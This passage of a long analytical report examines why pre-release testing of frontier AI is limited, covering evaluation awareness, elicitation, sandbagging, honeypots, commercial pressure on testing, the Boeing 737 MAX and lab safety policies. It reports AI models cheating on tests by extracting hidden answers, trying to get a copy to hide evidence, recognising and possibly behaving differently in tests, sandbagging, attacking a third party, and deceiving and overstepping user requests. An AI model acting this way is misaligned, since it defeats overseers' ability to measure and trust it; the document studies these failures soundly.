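| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

These figures can't be compared with Apollo's, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it. They do suggest that awareness affects behaviour, since a transcript must show an effect on some choice to score 6. But the choice might be trivial, and another model decides whether the awareness caused it. cheema also finds Anthropic's wording confusing about how common awareness is.

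A direct experiment would put a model in the same situations twice, changing only how strongly it believes it is being tested, and compare how often it misbehaves. Researchers could weaken that belief by making a scenario more realistic or by suppressing the internal signs of awareness. cheema calls a model *evaluation-invariant* if the change makes no difference to its behaviour, and notes that Anthropic's guidelines for Claude ask for this consistency. But on cheema's reading, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour.

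Without that estimate, testers can at least work out a worst case. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in the share a of tests that it recognises, and misbehaves in the rest as often as it would in real use. If testers observe misbehaviour at a rate m, the rate in real use is

m / (1 − a).

If *a* is 43%, the real rate is 1.75 times the observed rate, which is not a large correction for a rare event. But GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of ordinary evaluations when asked, and if *a* is 98.9%, the real rate could be 91 times the observed rate.

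If the testers see no misbehaviour, the trials that the model recognised as tests provide no evidence of how it will behave in deployment. Three thousand clean trials would normally show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 43% of them, only 1,710 trials count, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1 in 570. If it recognised 98.9%, only 33 count, and the limit is 1 in 11.

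The figure of 91 is probably too pessimistic, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The figure of 1.75 may be too optimistic, because it depends on the interpretability tools having missed nothing and on the unrecognised tests having been as tempting as the others. Scenarios that offer a model the chance to do something terrible are often the most contrived, so they may be the easiest to recognise. This is a good reason to make tests resemble real use, as OpenAI tries to do by replaying real conversations.

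METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating somewhat reassuring, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI detected and reported other misbehaviour. If a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

METR has the same reason to distrust a good result that a tester has to distrust a test framework that never reports a failure. The tester can plant a fault and see whether the framework catches it. METR thinks the equivalent check for AI requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release does not provide.

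### What a failed attempt shows about ability

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it is capable of doing so. If it doesn't, it may be incapable, or the testers may have given it the wrong instructions or tools.

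Their best evidence is a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in only 5% of cases. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software and tools through which a model works, and its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. Anyone relying on the 5% figure would have badly underestimated the model, and could not have known this from the original score.

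Better scaffolding, further training and examples in the prompt can all help testers *elicit* more from a model, meaning get it to show what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still learn the missing skills while working on it. Testers have no accepted method for telling when they have elicited everything.

The claim that completing a task "conclusively establishes the presence" of a capability is true only if the test is sound. An agent that does nothing can pass tasks in τ-bench, and a model that remembers a bug fix can pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted a hidden answer, it showed that it was good at finding hidden answers, but not that it could do the task. Testers have to rule out errors and cheating before they can treat a pass as a lower bound on the ability they meant to measure.

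Barnett and Thiergart's case against upper bounds is strongest for a model that acts on its own. For misuse by people, they accept that testers only need to be better than any attacker at eliciting what the model can do, even if they don't find everything. Testers have some advantages, since a developer can give them a version without safety training or let them train the model specifically for dangerous tasks. These advantages disappear if somebody steals or publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine what it does. Barnett and Thiergart also think testers in 2024 were far from good enough.

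A model acting on its own might use abilities that no human tester managed to elicit, or it might hide abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which is called *sandbagging*. Training can sometimes overcome sandbagging, but only if people have examples of the task done well, and they have none for attacks that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart describe a similar limit of *honeypots*, tests that give a model a chance to misbehave when it seems that nobody will notice. A model that misbehaves has shown that it is misaligned, but one that doesn't may have recognised the test.

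These points about what tests can prove are correct, but developers seldom need proof of a model's exact limit. They need reasonable confidence that the limit is below some dangerous level, and a rough measurement is enough if that level is far enough away. In June 2026, for example, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound because the model did too well, solving some tasks that no public model had solved before. But the model also misread complicated instructions at times and made poor choices in a more open-ended research task. Its results were roughly on trend, and a little further evidence from Anthropic was consistent with this. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate R&D" for leading projects lasting several weeks.

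Anthropic makes bounded claims too. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It admits some uncertainty and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model. Such safeguards make it less important that the upper bound on the model's abilities is correct.

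A larger margin protects against larger measurement errors. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that careful testing puts its time horizon at 10 hours. The model is then below the dangerous level unless the testers have underestimated its time horizon by a factor of 16 or more. That margin is fairly comfortable, although an underestimate that large isn't impossible. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives a margin of 14 if cheating counts as failure, about 2 if METR discards it, and none if it counts as success. METR could not have based a bounded claim on those figures, so it needed the other benchmarks and the trend.

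A margin also assumes that a model acquires harmless abilities well before the dangerous ones that testers watch for. Barnett and Thiergart object that both might appear together, for instance after a single training improvement. The steady trend in time horizons is some evidence against sudden jumps, at least for software. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its ability, is a more serious objection. A margin allows for measurement error, but a sandbagging model could hide a factor of 16 as easily as a factor of 2. In its February 2026 progress report, METR warned that capable models may hold back in evaluations, and said it had improved the automated monitors that look for this. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

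Even if a model is honest, the margin shrinks as the model improves. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. At that rate, a model series with a horizon of 10 hours today would reach 80 hours in a year, and a margin of 16 would shrink to 2. Testers would then need a much more precise measurement just as their tasks were becoming too easy to provide one. METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to bound Mythos 5 by testing alone. Measuring how long people take on fifty new 32-hour tasks, with two experts completing each, would alone require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

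## Why commercial pressure shortens testing

Testing that takes 3,200 hours of skilled work is expensive, and a product earns nothing while its developer waits for the results. So developers usually stop testing while they could still learn more from it.

In 1980 Kazuhira Okumoto and Amrit Goel, who had modelled how software failures become rarer during debugging, worked out when to stop testing to keep total costs lowest. A fault costs more to repair after release than before it, but every week of testing costs money and finds fewer faults than the last. If a late repair costs $10,000 more than an early one, and a week of testing costs $50,000, the developer saves money by stopping once testers expect to find fewer than five faults a week.

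### Who pays for the remaining faults

Okumoto and Goel counted only the developer's own costs, but a failure may also hurt customers and strangers. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that after T weeks of testing, the faults still in a product will cause expected damage of

D e^(−rT),

where D is the expected damage with no testing and r is the rate at which testing reduces it. The developer bears a share s of the damage and pays c for each week of testing and delay, so its total expected cost is

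cT + sD e^(−rT).

This is lowest when one more week would cost the developer exactly as much as it saved, which happens at

T* = (1/r) ln(rsD/c).

Let r be 0.1, so that each week removes about a tenth of the remaining expected damage, and let D be $1,000 million.

| Developer's share of the damage | Weekly cost | Weeks of testing | Expected damage after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $5 million | 30 | $50 million |
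| One fifth | $5 million | 14 | $250 million |
| One fifth | $10 million | 7 | $500 million |

A developer that bears a fifth of the damage saves about $40 million by stopping after 14 weeks instead of 30, while everyone else loses $160 million. If its share were below 5%, it would not test at all. The weekly cost might double, as in the last row, because a rival is about to launch and each week of delay now loses customers permanently.

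The expected damage after release is c/(rs), which does not depend on D. The developer of a more dangerous product tests it more, but stops at the same level of expected damage.

The model overstates how well testing works because it keeps r constant, although the remaining faults usually get harder to find. It also assumes that tests can find every fault. Suppose $200 million of the original damage comes from faults the tests cannot detect. A developer that bears all the damage will then stop after 28 weeks and leave $250 million of damage, as much as the developer in the second row. An outsider who saw only the damage could not tell whether the developer had stopped too soon or used the wrong tests.

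### Selling first and patching later

A car maker that finds a fault has to repair each car, but a software company can write one patch and send it to every customer. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents an economic model of this difference. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand customers as for a million, so a company with a large market has a reason to release early, with more bugs, and fix them afterwards.

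This can be sensible. In the illustration above, suppose that patches prevent three quarters of the damage that the remaining faults would otherwise cause. A developer that bears all the damage will test for 16 weeks instead of 30 and release a product with four times as much potential damage left in it. The expected damage after patching is still $50 million, and the product reaches customers 14 weeks sooner.

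The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* concludes that a software company with no competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The likely reason is that customers benefit from having the product sooner, but the company collects only part of that benefit. The 2003 version includes a competitor, and the company whose product offers customers more value then releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but the company makes up for this with earlier use and better patching.

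These results depend on patches arriving, and customers installing them, before the faults do much harm. A patch cannot help passengers on a plane that has already crashed, and an update can itself cause the failure, as CrowdStrike's did. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* examines a monopolist and finds that patching helps if customers can install patches cheaply or the company can develop them cheaply. Making the company liable for losses, which would raise s, works only in some conditions, depending largely on how losses vary between customers.

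Purdue University's lecture *Market Failure* lists several reasons companies sell insecure software, including that they face no liability, that they earn money only when the product ships, and that the first product often becomes the standard. A company that runs its software on its own machines bears more of the cost of defects than one that sells copies, but *Patching the Cloud* models this difference and finds that it does not lead to the extra caution one might expect.

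Competition can reward care if customers can see it. A hospital that buys dosing software every few years may avoid a supplier whose last version failed, and the supplier knows this. Before buying, customers can compare repair times much more easily than hidden faults. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that competition affected how long companies took to patch security flaws. Even companies in other markets had an effect if their products shared the flaw.

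### A race with one winner

A company that releases second can often still make money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a harsher case, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the first team to succeed matters.

Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and K. Each team chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus q, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − h, where h measures enmity, so when h is 1 a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

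Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same q. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/K, and winning instead of losing is worth qh to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

qh/K = 1/n, so q = K/(hn).

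If K/(hn) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when K is 1, calculated with Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (h) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that another team is close behind has a reason to cut safety precautions. A leader with a long lead can be careful without much risk of being overtaken.

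These teams already suffer fully from any disaster they cause, so making them liable would change nothing. They take the risk because losing is also bad for them. In the release model, by contrast, a developer that bears all the damage and all the losses from delay makes the best choice for everyone.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that only one team wins, that caution always slows a team down, and that nobody outside the race can intervene. Most software markets do not meet these assumptions. A company that ships a dangerous product may lose to a slower competitor, and safety work sometimes makes a product more useful. Even within the model, adding teams can make disaster less likely. If each team knows only its own capability, with K = 6 and h = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and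 a weak team seldom beats four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them and agreeing to limit the race. They offer no data, so the percentages are not forecasts of any real competition.

### What tight schedules do to software

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 papers on how time pressure affects programmers' work. Among those that measured results statistically, time pressure reduced quality in nine and improved it in three. Efficiency rose under pressure in seven, fell in two, and in another two improved under moderate pressure but not under too much.

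Pressure seems to affect testing most, because testing comes last and absorbs the delays of every earlier stage. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. A separate survey of eight failed projects found that developers on six of them had skipped quality checks because the delivery dates were too ambitious.

In one study of projects spread across several sites, the expected number of defects was 47% higher at the greatest time pressure than at the least. The study measured pressure by how many tasks people were doing at once, and multitasking may cause mistakes even without a deadline. At a telecommunications company, time pressure was the stated root cause of 40% of defects. The figure was 70% for faulty algorithms but only 17% for missing or wrong functions. These percentages may be too high, because a deadline is convenient for engineers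 to blame.

Other results are much less clear. A study at one company found no more defects in hurried projects than in others. A study of 66 projects linked tight schedules to more defects relative to project size, but tight budgets to fewer. An earlier survey, *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), also found conflicting results outside software. In auditing, time pressure harmed work on complex tasks more than on simple ones, but in simulated office work, greater demands did not reduce accuracy.

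The evidence is also less clear than the count of nine against three suggests. The count gives every paper equal weight, including one in which the loss of quality was so small that it could easily be due to chance. Kuutila and colleagues warn that studies that find no effect may be less likely to be published. Records from real projects are also hard to interpret because difficult projects tend to be both late and full of bugs, whether or not the lateness causes the bugs.

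Experiments avoid that problem, but they usually involve students and short tasks. In one with 130 students, those with less time to test a program found fewer defects each but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find 71% more defects than one unhurried tester for the same total effort. A company under pressure could therefore test better, but only if it used the time saved to add testers. In another experiment, students writing database queries under pressure got fewer right and did not work any faster.

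It is plausible that people under moderate pressure get more done per hour but usually make a worse product because they spend fewer hours on it. In most of the cost models that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed, a compressed schedule increases the total work, in some cases because programmers have to repair the extra mistakes later. A short study would record the faster work and miss the repairs. At one large software company, managers instead added periods with no assigned tasks, and the teams that had them met their release dates more often.

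### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest public account of how the aircraft passed its review.

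The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights, the one in use gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

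Boeing's case for the design depended on several assumptions that it had not properly tested or had reason to doubt:

| Assumption | What people at Boeing knew or did |
|---|---|
| Pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds | In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic" |
| One sensor was enough | An engineer asked in 2015 whether a single failure could set MCAS off, but the design stayed the same |
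| MCAS would shut down if its data were wrong | An engineer gave this answer to a colleague in 2016, but it did not shut down in either crash |
| The earlier safety analysis still applied | Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed in 2016 and did not repeat the analysis of what would happen if parts failed |

The first two assumptions were connected. Boeing expected pilots to deal with an unwanted activation, so its hazard assessment did not rate one as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. Yet the company had removed MCAS from the pilots' manual with permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, whose officials did not know about the redesign. Boeing had already run the most important test. The ten-second result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, so more testing would not have helped unless somebody had acted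 on the results.

The Committee documents a good deal of commercial pressure on Boeing, which was competing with a new Airbus model, the A320neo. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to the plane's electronics have broken anything, and considered cutting thousands more hours of flight-test support and simulator work. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The programme's general manager called it an "excitement generator" and said he wanted people to be thorough as well as prompt.

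Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots of earlier 737s to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on another 191, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. The minutes of a June 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system.

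The link between this pressure and the crashes is harder to show. The cut in testing hours came four years before the redesign, and nobody knows whether those hours would have exposed the fault. The engineers who asked about the sensor received technical answers, and Boeing told the Committee that its experts and pilots had judged that crews could manage a repeated activation. The chief project engineer said that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS depended on one sensor. If that is true, he cannot have knowingly accepted that risk to release the plane earlier.

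The evidence about training is stronger because the minutes record the motive. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification that would operate only in limited conditions, so the FAA did not examine it closely. A closer examination might also have missed the fault, but it is reasonable to infer that the lack of one contributed to the crashes.

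Democratic staff wrote the Committee's report, and Shepardson (2020), in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*, attributes its conclusions to the Committee's majority. Other investigators' findings support much of its technical account. The Indonesian accident report found that reliance on one sensor left the system vulnerable to a single failure, and an international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated certification documents after the redesign. Other causes also contributed. A mechanic had fitted a badly prepared second-hand sensor to the Lion Air plane, and the previous crew had not recorded how they regained control.

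After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the FAA drafted a review that found no breach of its rules. The plane had therefore passed verification, but checking the assumptions about pilots was part of validation.

According to a *Guardian* headline that the Committee cites, the consequences had cost Boeing $19 billion by January 2020, nearly fifty times the most it could have owed Southwest. In the release model, a developer with that much at stake would test for a long time, but only if its estimate of D were realistic. A company that expects pilots to correct every failure within four seconds will put the expected damage close to zero. Boeing's contract fixed the discount, but its estimate of the damage from a crash depended on a judgement about pilots that it had good commercial reasons not to question.

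### The case for releasing early

Testing delays the benefits of a useful product. By Waymo's figures, its cars have had about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. The fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so stopping it for one more week of tests would mean about 12 more injury crashes. But a less safe car released just as early would have injured more people.

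The release model can also include customers' losses from delay. Suppose each week of delay costs society $20 million, of which the developer bears $5 million and waiting customers bear the rest. The best time to release is then after 16 weeks. A developer that bears all the damage but only its own delay costs will wait 30 weeks, which is too long. If it bears a quarter of the damage, the same as its share of the delay costs, it will release after 16 weeks. A company that bears a low share of the damage therefore does not necessarily release too early. But sales lost to a rival are not a cost to society if the rival's product is equally good and customers buy that one.

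Customers also find faults that testers would be very likely to miss. One of the rarer faults in the IBM systems would make a given machine fail only about once in 5,000 years. Ten test machines would take 500 years, on average, to show the fault, but 10,000 customers' machines would show it about twice a year. People also use products in ways that no tester thought of, so keeping a product in the laboratory can delay the discovery of a fault without making the fault any less likely.

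This is a good argument for releasing a word processor early, since a crash may destroy an hour's work and a patch can prevent the next one. The argument is much weaker when the first failure can kill people, or when those who bear the risk get little of the benefit. It also depends on the developer recognising the failure and acting on it. After the Lion Air crash, airlines kept flying the MAX for more than four months, and the FAA grounded it only after the second crash.

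## How release schedules affect the testing of frontier AI

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and was preparing another model for October. Boeing spent years on the 737 MAX and needed FAA approval before airlines could fly it. A company that releases frontier models a few weeks apart has much less time for each one and mostly decides for itself how much testing is enough.

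### Evidence about testing time

On April 11, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week by 2025. The *Financial Times* relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). An unnamed current tester called the change reckless.

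When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a revised safety policy dated four days after the article. In it, the company writes that it can release better models more often than before and therefore needs "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that it runs before each major release, with slower work by human experts as an additional check. This is a reasonable partial answer, because automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, so fewer days do not necessarily mean less testing. But the *Financial Times* also reported that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, which automation does not explain.

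METR publicly raised a similar concern that month. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had evaluated OpenAI's o3 "in a relatively short time" and only with simple agent software, and that it would expect higher scores with more effort. METR had also been unable to set a confident upper limit on the abilities of an earlier model, o1-preview.

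In July 2026, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that some testers, whom it does not name, get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, by their own account.

The claim that testing periods have shrunk to days therefore rests mainly on anonymous accounts. The testers have a good reason to stay anonymous if they depend on AI companies for access, and two news organisations heard similar accounts 15 months apart. But people who talk to journalists may be describing the worst cases. Practice also varies, with some outside reviewers getting more than 20 working days with a model before its release and others getting no access at all.

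The best written evidence that a schedule can crowd out good testing comes from Anthropic's own safety rules. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the interval for fully reassessing a model from three months of accumulated improvements to six. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced teams to "prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". The problem came from the reassessment schedule rather than from a rival or a launch date, but frequent releases would put testers in the same position.

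### What a longer testing period would buy

Suppose a tester can run 2,000 trials a day. In 15 working days she runs 30,000, and if none fails, she can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. In three days she runs 6,000 and can claim only 1 in 2,000. If she also has to share her daily allowance equally with four other teams, she runs 1,200 and can claim only 1 in 400.

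That is a real loss, but even the longer test includes far fewer than the 3 billion trials without a failure needed to support a claim of one failure in a billion prompts, and no plausible delay would allow that many.

Extra time probably helps more with work that requires human thought. A tester with three days is unlikely to build tools like those that made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting memory errors. She also needs time to read what the model did, find out why it failed and fix faults in her tests.

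Some tests are hard to speed up. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to study the biological risks of its models, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish (Anthropic, 2026).

Waiting also puts a company further behind when its rivals are improving quickly. In METR's data since 2024, the length of the tasks that models can do has doubled roughly every four months. At that pace, a company that tested a new model for six months would release it when it could do tasks only about a third as long as a rival's newest model could. This assumes that the companies started level and the rival did not wait. A two-week delay would put the company only about 8% behind.

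The journalists' sources describe lost testing time, but none of this evidence shows how many faults longer testing would have found. A company could measure this by giving the same model to two equally skilled teams, one for three days and one for six weeks, and later comparing their lists with the faults that appeared in use. Longer testing would not have found faults that the tests do not measure, such as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

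A company can estimate how many faults its testers have missed by using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, with 10 faults on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 30 in total. The two teams together found 25, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy faults. The company would need to give two outside teams enough time to produce useful lists separately, but it would then have some evidence about whether to keep testing.

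### Access that depends on the developer

Testers are short of both time and access to the model. According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limit prevents them from running large or thorough evaluations before the release.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks. However, he describes an incentive, and the article reports no case in which a company cut off a tester for a critical finding. Contracts provide firmer evidence, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

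*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators are distrusted because they are close to the industry and share investors and funders with it.

Good tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. The information for a benchmark with 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million, not including the cost of running the tests.

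Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. Outsiders with more access have more opportunity to steal or tamper with a model, and they may also make mistakes. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company set up a test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

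Anthropic has tried to reduce the conflict of interest. Under its current policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and success, and they get about 30 days to comment. But the policy requires such a review only when a report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for one. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, at about the same time as Anthropic's board. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board considers the report.

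Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, questions whether the weeks before release are the right time to test. He argues that a clever misaligned model would do harm earlier, during training or the company's own evaluations. The Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since OpenAI's models carried it out during a safety test. If he is right, a longer wait between training and release would not be enough, and outsiders would need access to the model during training.

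### Policies that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's 2025 policy covers the case in which a rival is less careful. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then make the change only if:

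- it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause covers safeguards and does not mention shorter tests, though weaker safeguards may also take less time to test. Elsewhere in the policy, OpenAI promises outside evaluations of a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that deeper testing is needed, and only "when available and feasible".

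*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions to the update. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause showed that competitive pressure governs the company's decisions, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saw a race to the bottom. Others praised the company for publishing the policy and making its risk categories clearer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given some further training).

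The first condition makes sense for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from a rival's unguarded model, a second model with somewhat better safeguards adds little danger. The condition works less well for accidents. If five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 4.9%, and the fifth company adds nearly as much as the first. OpenAI's policy allows for this in principle, because the company would have to find that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. But OpenAI would make that judgement itself, while a rival was already selling a competing product.

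Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy specified the safeguards that each level of capability would require and included a commitment to pause if those safeguards were not ready (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with two lists. One sets out what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to following the second list if other companies do not.

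Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards without help. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to *Business Insider*, according to Firstpost. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

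According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. The old policy did lead Anthropic to build stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it activated in May 2025, so some of them go too far in concluding that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Ambiguous tests are also a real problem, because a rule to stop when a model crosses a threshold does not work if nobody can tell whether it has.

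The new policy still contains two promises to delay, both for models able to automate AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In both cases, the company loses relatively little by waiting. Anthropic makes no such promise if a careless rival is close behind, which is when a leader has the most reason to cut safety in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. It says it would strongly consider pausing even then. Perhaps it would, but its promises to delay when it has less to lose give outsiders little assurance of that.

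### Models that companies held back

In 2026 both companies nevertheless gave up time or sales for the sake of safety:

| When | What the company did | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations | A leap in its ability to hack | Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public in June, with added safeguards |
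| Early August | OpenAI paused work on its Astra model that did not meet new security rules | Tests that could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September |
| By mid-August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra results | The largest run was still on hold on August 18 |
| Late September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Poor results in tests of honesty and obedience | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |

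The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview used it to secure their own software. A later review by Epoch AI confirmed a jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but found that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Anthropic had therefore held back a product on good but incomplete evidence.

Astra is a clearer case of a company following a rule it had already written. OpenAI's policy required it to halt development of a model with Critical abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule this out, one day after the company reached that conclusion. OpenAI paused the activities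 that did not meet its stricter controls and promised to let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known about the danger, and the White House learned of the delay because OpenAI volunteered the information, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI writes that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figures. The company told reporters that the new safeguards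 were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically, but its post lists the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. The post also describes measures that OpenAI took immediately after the attack, so at least some of the improvement came only after a model had harmed somebody else. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that it had not previously monitored all of the training and other runs in which models could use tools.

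Six weeks after announcing that pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

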